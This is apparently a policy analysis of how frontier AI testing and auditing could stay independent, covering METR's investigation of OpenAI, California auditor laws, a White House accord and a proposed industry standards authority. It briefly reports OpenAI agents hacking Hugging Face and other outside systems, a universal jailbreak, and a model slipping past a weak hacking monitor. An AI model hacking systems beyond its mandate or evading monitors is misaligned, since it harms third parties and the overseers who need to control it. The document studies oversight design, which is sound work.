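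The second investigation followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

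OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover. METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The original plan allowed two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days, and it shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR thought the extra data greatly strengthened its report. It also wrote that it was aware its conduct might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected its judgement when drafting and redacting.

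OpenAI appears to have been generous, but it had no obligation to be. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. The reader suggested that a law could require this for incidents above a set severity if companies wouldn't grant it voluntarily.

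Testers need more than money to get enough computing power. METR could have bought $400,000 worth of access with less than 1% of its reported commitments, but it also needed OpenAI to grant unusually high usage limits so that it could get through the transcripts quickly. An unreleased model normally runs on machines that its developer controls, so the developer can limit how fast testers work. Testers could avoid this by running a copy of the model on their own machines, but the copy would need protection from theft. A body with early access to every frontier lab's models would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

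Evaluators also compete with the labs for staff. In *Quick takes*, Barnes says that METR, which she founded, has trouble recruiting partly because AI companies' pay is "skyrocketing". A tester who hopes to work for a lab one day has a reason not to offend it, even if the lab doesn't pay the tester's salary now. Barnes lists free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body, so it doesn't have to ask companies for money. Gadinis reports that it received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before launch, found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many kinds of request) and published the result. So an evaluator that relies on voluntary access can still sometimes publish bad news. But according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, companies currently grant access at their own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release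 at a time. Even a lab that tolerates an embarrassing finding might not accept one that blocks a release.

### How California registers AI auditors

On 9 September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside AI assessors. Both let the company under assessment choose and pay its assessor.

AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. This audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law, so a test of what a model can do might not count. Auditors must disclose their methods and any standards they apply, and the public can report misconduct to the state.

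The law forbids auditors from evaluating their own work or having interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, but reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. Accountants licensed in the state can follow their profession's rules instead.

The audit report must describe any gaps in the auditor's access. That information would be useful to outsiders, but the law doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company. The law directs auditors to use widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist, so it doesn't supply the written standard that Gadinis says is missing.

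The second law covers "independent verification organisations", auditors that the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state to publish its designation criteria by January 2028. Companies may pay these organisations at reasonable market rates, but no payment may depend on the result. Each organisation must report relevant changes in its funding every year. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary and the first in the nation, but Legilist's *HB 797* (2026) lists a similar law that Virginia enacted in April.

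The ban on paying by result is sensible but fairly weak, because a company can still reward a lenient assessor by rehiring it. The law also makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so companies have a reason to get an audit and to look for a lenient auditor. California has so far regulated who may be an assessor more than who chooses one, and the old system in Gujarat had much the same weakness.

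### Safeguards, in the order a designer would meet them

The first decision is who assigns the tester. The Standards Body could use its own staff or draw an outside team by lot from those with the right skills and no recent ties to the lab. Few teams can test for biological risks, so some draws might include only two or three. Publishing every assignment would help outsiders spot a rigged draw. With five equally eligible teams, a lab would have less than a one in a hundred chance of drawing the same team in four reviews running.

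The tester then needs a fee that covers the cost of the work and doesn't depend on the verdict. Based on the Gujarat prices, a simple check is to compare the fee with an independent estimate of what the tests should cost. A fee far below the estimate probably means the tester is skipping some of them. For work inside the Standards Body, the equivalent check would be to track the computing time spent on each review. A steady fall without a good technical reason would be a bad sign.

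Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would be harder to copy. If testers earned more for agreeing with a recheck, a tester who found a danger that the recheck missed would lose money. A safer scheme would penalise testers for missing problems that others found, but never for finding additional ones.

Held-out tests work only while the questions stay secret. If the model runs on the lab's machines, the lab may be able to record the questions during the first test. Testers would then have to replace them after each use or run the model where the lab can't watch. To find out whether questions have leaked, testers can write new ones of the same kind and difficulty. If a model refuses 99% of the old dangerous requests but only 90% of the new ones, its developer has probably seen the old ones or trained on something very similar.

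Rechecks are the safeguard most worth copying from Gujarat. A second team should do them, and neither the lab nor the first team should know in advance which results the second team will repeat. With only 20 frontier models a year, rechecking a fifth of the models would leave 16 without a recheck. Rechecking a fifth of the tests on every model would be better and would cost about the same.

Some rechecks should also use the version that customers get. The Gujarat plants knew when the auditor was coming, so they could run their pollution controls harder that day. A lab could similarly add safeguards for the test and loosen them after launch.

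If the second team keeps finding problems that the first one missed, the first team is being lenient or careless. But two teams that never disagree may both be testing well or both be missing the same problems. Duflo and her colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) for checking the checkers, in which a supervisor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. An AI body could do this quite easily by giving its testers a model with a known hidden fault and seeing whether they catch it.

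The next safeguard is guaranteed access, which the labs should agree to before anyone knows what the tests will find. The agreement should name the models covered, including internal ones, and specify whether testers can see the raw reasoning, how heavily they can use the models and for how long. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an earlier METR statement, said that METR had piloted informal evaluations with the labs but did not yet have formal access commitments. The Standards Body should have those commitments from the start.

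A lab could still honour such an agreement slowly or in part, so the Standards Body should publish a log of its requests and how long each took to fulfil. Growing delays would suggest that access was failing, especially if they followed a harsh evaluation. The Standards Body should also announce which labs are taking part before testing begins, so that none can withdraw unnoticed.

Testers who publish failures also have to report models that a lab withdraws before the verdict. Otherwise a lab that expects to fail can withdraw its model and leave no public record. Testers may have to delay publishing some details while the lab fixes a vulnerability, and keep others secret permanently, but they can still publish the verdict. The lab should have no power to approve what they publish.

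Redactions need a separate check. METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report using both the redacted and unredacted drafts, and commented publicly on Anthropic's redaction decisions. The Standards Body could give an outside reviewer the same role.

A long run of passes with no failures or withdrawals is worrying because it could mean that the testers are lenient, though it could also mean that labs fix their models before submitting them. The spread of scores would help to show which. In Gujarat, auditors' readings bunched just inside the pollution limit, but the rechecks didn't. If many models barely pass and fresh tests don't show the same bunching, the testers have probably been adjusting borderline scores in the labs' favour.

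The last safeguard is to limit moves between the labs and the Standards Body. California's registry law bars people from auditing a company if, in the previous 12 months, they had material responsibility there for what is being audited. It also bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company during the audit. An earlier draft would have banned them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but legislators dropped that clause, so an auditor can join the company as soon as the audit ends.

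A waiting period would be more useful for AI testers, but they would give up a lot of money. If the Standards Body wants good people to accept one, it will have to pay them well and perhaps support them while they wait.

The Standards Body should publish how many of its testers leave for labs they have tested. A high number wouldn't prove bias, since labs also want to hire good testers. A better check would be to repeat some of the last tests that departing staff ran on their future employers' models. If the repeat tests found more missed problems than usual, the waiting period would be too short.

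## Supervision by the US government

The Standards Body could promise to assign testers at random and publish its failures, then quietly stop doing both. A federal supervisor could hold it to such promises and give it powers that no private organisation has. But the supervisor has its own interests, and the US government's response to Hassabis in 2026 shows how much those interests matter.

### What a supervisor could add

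Government supervision would be most valuable for its power to make labs pay. A private watchdog can bill a lab, but only the government can make it illegal to sell a frontier model without paying. A lab that objected to a verdict would then have to dispute it rather than withdraw its funding.

A supervisor that approves the rules can also reject a pass mark that is too low, provided its staff can recognise one. Those staff would have to come from the same small pool of experts as the labs' own testers. If the supervisor can reject a rule but not change it, the old standard stays in force after each rejection, so a board that preferred the old standard could keep it by submitting drafts it expected the supervisor to reject.

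Approval would also give the labs some legal protection. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint slowdown in development could easily look like an agreement to limit output. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't apply to commission rates the exchange had fixed under the SEC's supervision. Congress could write a similar exemption for a slowdown the supervisor approved. It would have to word the exemption narrowly, or the labs might use it to keep rivals out.

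Appeals would protect a lab from an unfair verdict, including one that a competitor had influenced from its seat on the board. Appeals would have to be fast, because rivals could catch up while the lab waited.

Appeals alone would bring the supervisor only cases in which a lab thought the testers had been too strict, because a lab has no reason to appeal a pass. To catch lenient testing, the supervisor would have to examine passes on its own initiative. It could, for instance, review the files on one in five passing models, chosen at random, and have the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation rerun some of the tests.

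### Bessent's plan for a body under the SEC

Within a week of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, according to Claims Journal's version of the story, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and President Trump had not yet seen it. All this came from anonymous sources, who said the plan could still change.

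The plan was meant to satisfy AI labs and Wall Street firms, and would give both a larger role in setting safety standards. The labs wanted predictable rules after the June restrictions, which Anthropic and OpenAI considered excessive. Wall Street firms wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking. Banks could usefully counter the labs' influence on cybersecurity standards, since they would be among the first victims of a weak one. But they have less at stake in a test for biological weapons. Anthropic and OpenAI were also considering selling shares to the public, and a bank that hoped to manage either sale would have a reason to please the lab.

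Bessent's plan left unclear how the government would fund the regulator, which tests it would run and what the SEC would do. Hassabis's essay left open the same questions about money.

Competition with China put pressure on the administration both for and against regulation. That same week the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive American ones, and AI-related shares fell. Claims Journal reports that officials then sped up their work on clearer rules. But David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI czar who still advised Trump, blamed the Chinese success on America "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. His complaint applies much more to the last phase of Hassabis's plan, when models would have to pass a review before release, than to a voluntary review.

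### A private rulebook and a stalled order

The administration then chose a less formal approach. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House brought together OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August to end the confusion over frontier models. The result was a voluntary testing framework that the administration didn't publish, and smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy. They had a point, since a company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen. When a lab passes, outsiders also can't tell how demanding the standard was.

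Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, objected on other grounds, arguing in an excerpt published in the institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that the White House had overlooked what the regulation was supposed to achieve. The objection matters here because a supervisor can check whether testers are too lenient only if someone has decided what the tests are for.

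The administration also drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cites two people who had seen a draft. The draft had circulated inside the government for some weeks, but the order stalled.

If signed, the order could have started only the voluntary phase of Hassabis's plan. A president can direct federal agencies and set conditions on what they buy, but needs a law to impose a levy on private companies.

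### The President's post and the senators' ideas

On 14 September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Gadinis reports. Taken literally, this leaves no role for an independent supervising agency.

Two senators wanted much stronger government control. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, wanted an office that could block a model's release from the day the office opened, a power Hassabis would postpone until the tests had been shown to work. Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, went further and called for a pause until a new cabinet agency was in place. The labs would then want the agency to open quickly, but they would also have a strong reason to lobby for a weak one.

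Representatives Obernolte and Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act in June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Congress was at an impasse by the end of September, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the recommendations of the House AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Trump still opposed federal legislation.

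### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. The same day, Trump signed an executive order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

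The terms fit on one page, and the signatures take up another. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes much of the text, which commits each company to four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
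2. An internal team to check that these controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company fixes what they find.

Under the third layer, companies "partner with" the auditor, so each company would presumably choose its own. The clause doesn't mention payment, but the company is the obvious payer. This is the same issuer-pays arrangement, without the random assignment or rechecks that made auditors more honest in Gujarat. The accord also doesn't define who counts as independent, and none of the four layers sends the auditor's findings to the government or the public.

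Another weakness is that the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a lab designs a monitor to catch only the crudest hacking attempts. If it catches those, an honest auditor can report that it works, even though the model can easily get around it. A common standard would close this gap, but for now the companies would write the standard for their own audits. They agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

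The board committee looks more promising. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. A committee that heard such warnings directly might have acted on them. But directors owe duties to the company, and a committee that wanted to delay an important release would be arguing against the company's commercial interest.

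The accord has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements. The White House announced no way to enforce it, although the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called it "morally binding". He also told reporters that the companies were "really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). As rivals, the companies have an incentive to expose one another's failures, but all six would suffer if a scandal led Congress to regulate them. Zuckerberg said that the company leaders had drafted the list of principles themselves.

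Other laws could still make the promises partly enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, which might include a lab that advertised an outside audit and never held one. However, Duball notes that Trump left the FTC off his list of agencies that would deal with bad actors. States have gone further than the accord in one respect. Gadinis notes that since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days.

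### How Washington received it

The administration presented the accord as its preferred approach. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", and Zuckerberg used the same words.

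Londoño was friendlier to the accord than he had been to the August framework. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026), he called it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but warned that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered. Unlike the August framework, the accord was published by Trump, so anyone can now compare a company's conduct with its promises, which bears on Londoño's earlier criticism.

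The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns of extreme risks from AI, covered the accord on the same day as Londoño. Its newsletter, *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices and explains that "super intelligence" in the title refers to AI broadly. The term usually means a system far more capable than people, so a reader could otherwise conclude that the accord covers only machines that don't exist yet.

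### Why a private regulator needs an act of Congress

No existing law appears to let a federal agency delegate AI oversight to a private body. The SEC's power over FINRA comes from a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act that covers associations of brokers and dealers, and AI labs are neither. If a lab sells shares to the public, the SEC can regulate what it tells investors, but that doesn't let the SEC decide whether the lab may release a model.

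Bessent's plan would therefore have needed a new law before its regulator could compel anyone. Congress has passed such laws for other industries. In 2005 it authorised a private organisation, supervised by the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, to write and enforce reliability standards for the electricity grid. In 2020 it created a private authority for horse racing, supervised by the FTC. For AI, Congress could assign supervision to the SEC, the Treasury, a new agency or the Commerce Department, which already has a testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology describes a blueprint from a frontier developer that would make this centre the government's main evaluator.

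The Constitution also limits how much power Congress can give to a private body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set wages and hours for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which industry boards proposed prices and a federal commission decided. Since then, lawyers have generally understood that a private regulator must be subordinate to a public one.

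A federal appeals court enforced this requirement in 2022, when it found the horse-racing law unconstitutional because the FTC could reject the private authority's rules but couldn't rewrite them. Within two months, Congress gave the FTC the power to rewrite them. A law for AI should give the supervising agency the same power from the start. This would also keep a board from protecting an old standard by submitting bad drafts, because the agency could rewrite them.

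FINRA faced a similar challenge when it tried to expel Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage firm, through an expedited process and Alpine sued. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA couldn't expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. An immediate expulsion would probably have put Alpine out of business before any public official had looked at the case. The court let the rest of the proceeding continue, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

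The ruling covers FINRA's heaviest sanction, and it isn't clear how it would apply to AI. A lab whose new model failed could usually keep selling its old ones, so it would have a weaker case than Alpine, but a startup with a single product might be in a similar position to Alpine. The simplest precaution is for the supervisor to review a failing verdict, at the lab's request, before it becomes final. The model could stay off the market during the review, because blocking a release for two weeks does much less damage than closing a business.

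The law on levies is more encouraging. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a charge on telecommunications companies that subsidises phone and internet service. A private corporation helps calculate the charge, but the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision, and Congress has described what the money is for. A levy on AI labs could work the same way, with the Standards Body estimating what it needed for testing and the supervisor setting the charge.

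### Less dependence on industry, more on the White House

These legal requirements all strengthen the supervising agency, but the Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* strengthened the President's control over such agencies. The case arose after Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, in 2025, although the law allowed her removal only for specified causes such as neglect of duty. According to Gadinis, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve has answered to the White House since the decision.

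He concludes that the proposals from Sanders, Thune and the Treasury have the same flaw, because supervision in each ends with an official whom the President can fire at will. He says the Treasury's version of the body would report to a Treasury official, whereas Bloomberg's sources said it would report to the SEC. The plan may have changed between July and September. The difference matters less than it once would have, but it still matters because the SEC has several commissioners who vote on rules after public comment. A president who wanted a weaker standard would leave more evidence there than in a conversation with a single official.

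If a lab's most capable model failed a test for biological risk a week after a Chinese rival released a better model, the lab couldn't withhold its levy, but it could tell the President that the testers were helping China. The President could then tell the supervisor to lower the pass mark, or replace the supervisor with someone who would. The reaction to Kimi K3 makes this easy to imagine. That would make the supervisor a new route for the industry's influence, especially for companies whose leaders already meet the President.

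A lab that the President dislikes could also face pressure. Basu describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman", and the June export-control order targeted models from his company, Anthropic. Officials had a specific worry about a jailbreak, so the order doesn't show that politics decided the case. But Anthropic's executives and the public would find it hard to be sure whether politics had decided a future refusal.

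The definition of independence so far covers only pressure from funders. A watchdog under federal supervision must also be able to reach a verdict that the President dislikes. These protections conflict, because a supervisor with the power to overrule an industry-friendly board could also overrule a strict one.

There is a good case for some political control. A decision to coordinate a slowdown would affect the whole economy and perhaps the balance of power with China. An elected president has a better claim to make that decision than a group of experts or executives, because voters can't remove the board of a private body. The president's claim is much weaker for judging a single test result, where the question is whether a model did something dangerous.

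The law could give the supervisor full power over the rules, including the pass mark, but require it to publish its reasons and apply any change only to models submitted later. The supervisor could reverse an individual verdict only on appeal or after one of its random checks, and only on the basis of the test record. Congress could also write the levy formula into the law, so that an angry official couldn't cut the watchdog's budget as the SEC cut the PCAOB's. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned who may fire an official. Congress can still tell officials which procedures to follow, and a lab or a member of the public with standing could ask a court to enforce them.

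The SEC appoints the PCAOB's members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that protected them from removal without good cause. If the federal supervisor appointed the Standards Body's independent members, the President might gain influence over them too, which is another reason to have academies and consumer groups choose them instead. Gadinis's private standard-setter would avoid this problem, but it couldn't force unwilling labs to pay.

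As of 13 October 2026, the six companies' commitments were still voluntary, and Hassabis's proposal had no federal supervisor. Trump could start its voluntary phase by reviving the draft order, but someone in the White House would have to take charge of that work. On the day of the accord, Scribner and colleagues reported that Trump expected to choose a new AI czar within three or four days. Making payment compulsory would require Congress to act.

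## How other AI developers responded

Several leading AI developers praised Hassabis's essay within a week. In their reported comments, they welcomed the idea of a testing body but did not say who should fund it. Congress would find it easier to make AI companies pay for testing if the companies had already agreed to.

### Praise without a word about money

The early supporters Kahn lists include Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis. Jack Dorsey of the payments company Block and Aaron Levie of the cloud storage company Box also endorsed the idea. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk of xAI called it "a thoughtful framework overall and certainly a good starting point for discussions".

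Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called the framework "excellent", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He wrote that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems and use the tests to develop standards for policy.

None of the comments that Kahn and Axios quote mentions industry funding. Block and Box would probably never have a frontier model, so their leaders were endorsing a watchdog that other companies would pay for. Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic might have to pay, but they may have ignored the cost because it would be small. In the invented example with five labs, the largest would pay only 0.15% of its revenue. But a lab that has never said how it would pay can still object to the formula later. Anyone drafting a charter should get each lab's written position on a compulsory levy before counting it as a supporter.

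### The objections from Meta, Nvidia and Cohere

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). But Meta doesn't seem to oppose outside testing itself. It gave METR access to its most capable internal model in February, and Zuckerberg signed the White House accord, which promises an external auditor. Meta may have accepted both arrangements because they left it with much more control than a standing regulator would.

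Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, objected to the warnings behind the plan. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him saying the prediction that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science". Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train their models, so it would have a lot to lose from a slowdown.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. A fair levy wouldn't resolve his objection, which is about who controls the standards.

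Developers of downloadable, or open-weight, models had reasons for suspicion before any lab began setting up a regulator. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. Labs with closed models stand to gain from such scrutiny. Even if the warnings are right, an open-weight developer would have good reason to want a say in rules that its competitors helped write.

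### Amodei's aviation regulator

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a rival design in June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and proposes regulating them on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would have to test models above a threshold of computing power for four risks:

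- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control of AI systems
- automated research that could speed up the other three.

The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

The company's accompanying proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, gives the most detailed position on funding of any of the three labs. It would require each covered developer to regularly engage at least one independent evaluator (Anthropic, 2026). Without further rules, developers would pay their own evaluators, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. Anthropic suggests government funding or a pooled industry fund instead, so that no evaluator depends on a particular developer. It also warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate the evaluators and assign highly rated ones at random,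 particularly in high-stakes cases.

Anthropic presents pooled funding and random assignment of evaluators as options in its framework. These measures are close to the arrangement that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat. But because they are optional, a law could follow the rest of the framework and still let each lab choose and pay its own evaluator.

Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $200 million in revenue and a $300 million research budget would be exempt no matter how dangerous its model was. Hassabis's plan would cover the same startup if its model scored high enough. Anthropic's version protects small companies better, but it leaves a gap that will widen as dangerous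 models get cheaper to train. Anthropic acknowledges that a capability threshold may make sense over time.

Axios describes Amodei's agency as able to block a model immediately, from its first day. The framework is more cautious. It offers policymakers a range of options and allows for a lighter approach at first. Under one option, the agency would have to go to court before imposing a remedy. Under another, it could act only on a specific violation, not on its own assessment of the risk. Violations would include a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or a finding that the deployed model posed a significant risk of catastrophe.

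The second option would protect labs from a hostile official but make a lenient evaluator much more dangerous. If the evaluator wrongly passed a model, the agency would have to show that the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or lacked enough time or access. Random assignment would then be far more important than its inclusion in a list of suggestions implies.

David Sacks, the Trump adviser, called Amodei's agency "a DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. According to Fortune (2026), he argued that models would wait in long queues for approval while China accepted no such constraints. Kahn reported that Sacks had been much more favourable to Hassabis's plan, which he thought better than direct government regulation. This suggests that people around the President found the industry-funded design more acceptable.

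### Altman's international forum

Altman suggested an international forum at a lunch with heads of state during the G7 summit on 17 June, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He then set out the idea in the Financial Times. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the United States would lead a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. The forum would set standards, analyse risks and make AI available to countries and companies that follow the rules.

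Altman cited the IAEA, global aviation safety rules and international financial standards as models. In a passage that Reece (2026) quotes, he wrote that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" and that democratic institutions must not cede this responsibility to the labs. That seems to rule out a standard-setter run by the labs.

The forum's main leverage would be access to frontier models and markets. This could sway a country that wants American AI, but it would probably have less effect on an American lab that already has the models, unless governments agreed to close their markets to it. SiliconANGLE also points out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, but outsiders can see little of how a lab trains a model.

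The published accounts of Altman's plan don't specify who would fund it. If he also copied the IAEA's funding model, member governments would pay, and the forum could face the kind of late payments that have left the agency short of cash.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | FINRA | FAA | IAEA, among others |
| Who pays | Mostly industry | Government or a pooled industry fund, among the options | Not stated |
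| Who sets the standard | The Standards Body, at first in consultation with labs | Congress and a federal agency | The forum |
| Who tests | The Standards Body, with federal agencies for national security | Qualified private evaluators or a government agency | Not stated |
| Who can block a release | Nobody at first. Later, a model that failed couldn't enter the US market | The government, possibly only through a court | Not stated |

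The three designs could be combined. A federal agency could hold the power to block releases that Amodei proposes, a levy could pay for Hassabis's testers, and Altman's forum could get other countries to accept the results. Hassabis's proposal most clearly commits the industry to paying, while Anthropic has thought hardest about how to stop payment from influencing the evaluator. A drafter would do well to combine Hassabis's funding source with Anthropic's safeguards.

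### From the essay to the Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By the time Hassabis moved away from running Google DeepMind in August, his essay had prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a body of their own, according to Gold. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development and asked companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Hassabis, Altman and Musk publicly supported his call for a slowdown that month. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three labs had been talking before Amodei made the call.

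Meanwhile, on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer called for a law setting mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) quotes him as saying that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body that followed Hassabis's proposal.

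Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a safety group without government oversight. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a federal role. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the federal plan stalled when the draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, in a more detailed Chinese account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, and adds that the White House told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government stepped in any further.

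The Authority's four main jobs would be to support third-party testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into specific practices, and certify outside auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. Some members doubted that the Commerce Department's testing centre had enough resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement its work.

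The working group was also discussing who might lead the Authority as chief executive or chair. The names included:

- Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump White House on AI until June 2026
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and venture capitalist.

金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that the labs had approached Krishnan about becoming chief executive. 李 lists him only as a candidate and says some of the people on the list had not been formally contacted. Hassabis isn't among the reported names.

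None of these four runs a frontier lab, which is a good start, but they would still need to disclose their investments. Krishnan is a former general partner at the venture capital firm a16z, and Friedberg's holdings could matter as much as a former job.

The possible scientific advisers have more obvious conflicts. Paul Christiano advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Beth Barnes runs METR, which might want the Authority to certify it as an auditor. Both know the subject very well. As advisers, they could help design tests without voting on pass marks or certifications.

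By 28 September the reports had given no budget, payment formula or board composition. The table compares the details they did include with the July plan.

| Feature | July plan | Standards Authority as reported in September | Did the safeguard survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Yes | None | No |
| Funding | Mostly industry | No terms reported | There was no safeguard to keep |
| Independent majority on the board | Promised in an interview | Board not described | Unknown |
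| Open-source board members | Yes | Not described | Unknown |
| Tests by the body itself | Yes | Under discussion | Undecided |
| Held-out tests | Eventually | Not described | Unknown |
| Outside auditors | Encouraged | Certified by the Authority | Yes, in a stronger form |
| Mandatory passes | Possible later | Enforcement powers not set out | Not without a new law |
| Coordinated slowdown | If necessary | Not described | Unknown |

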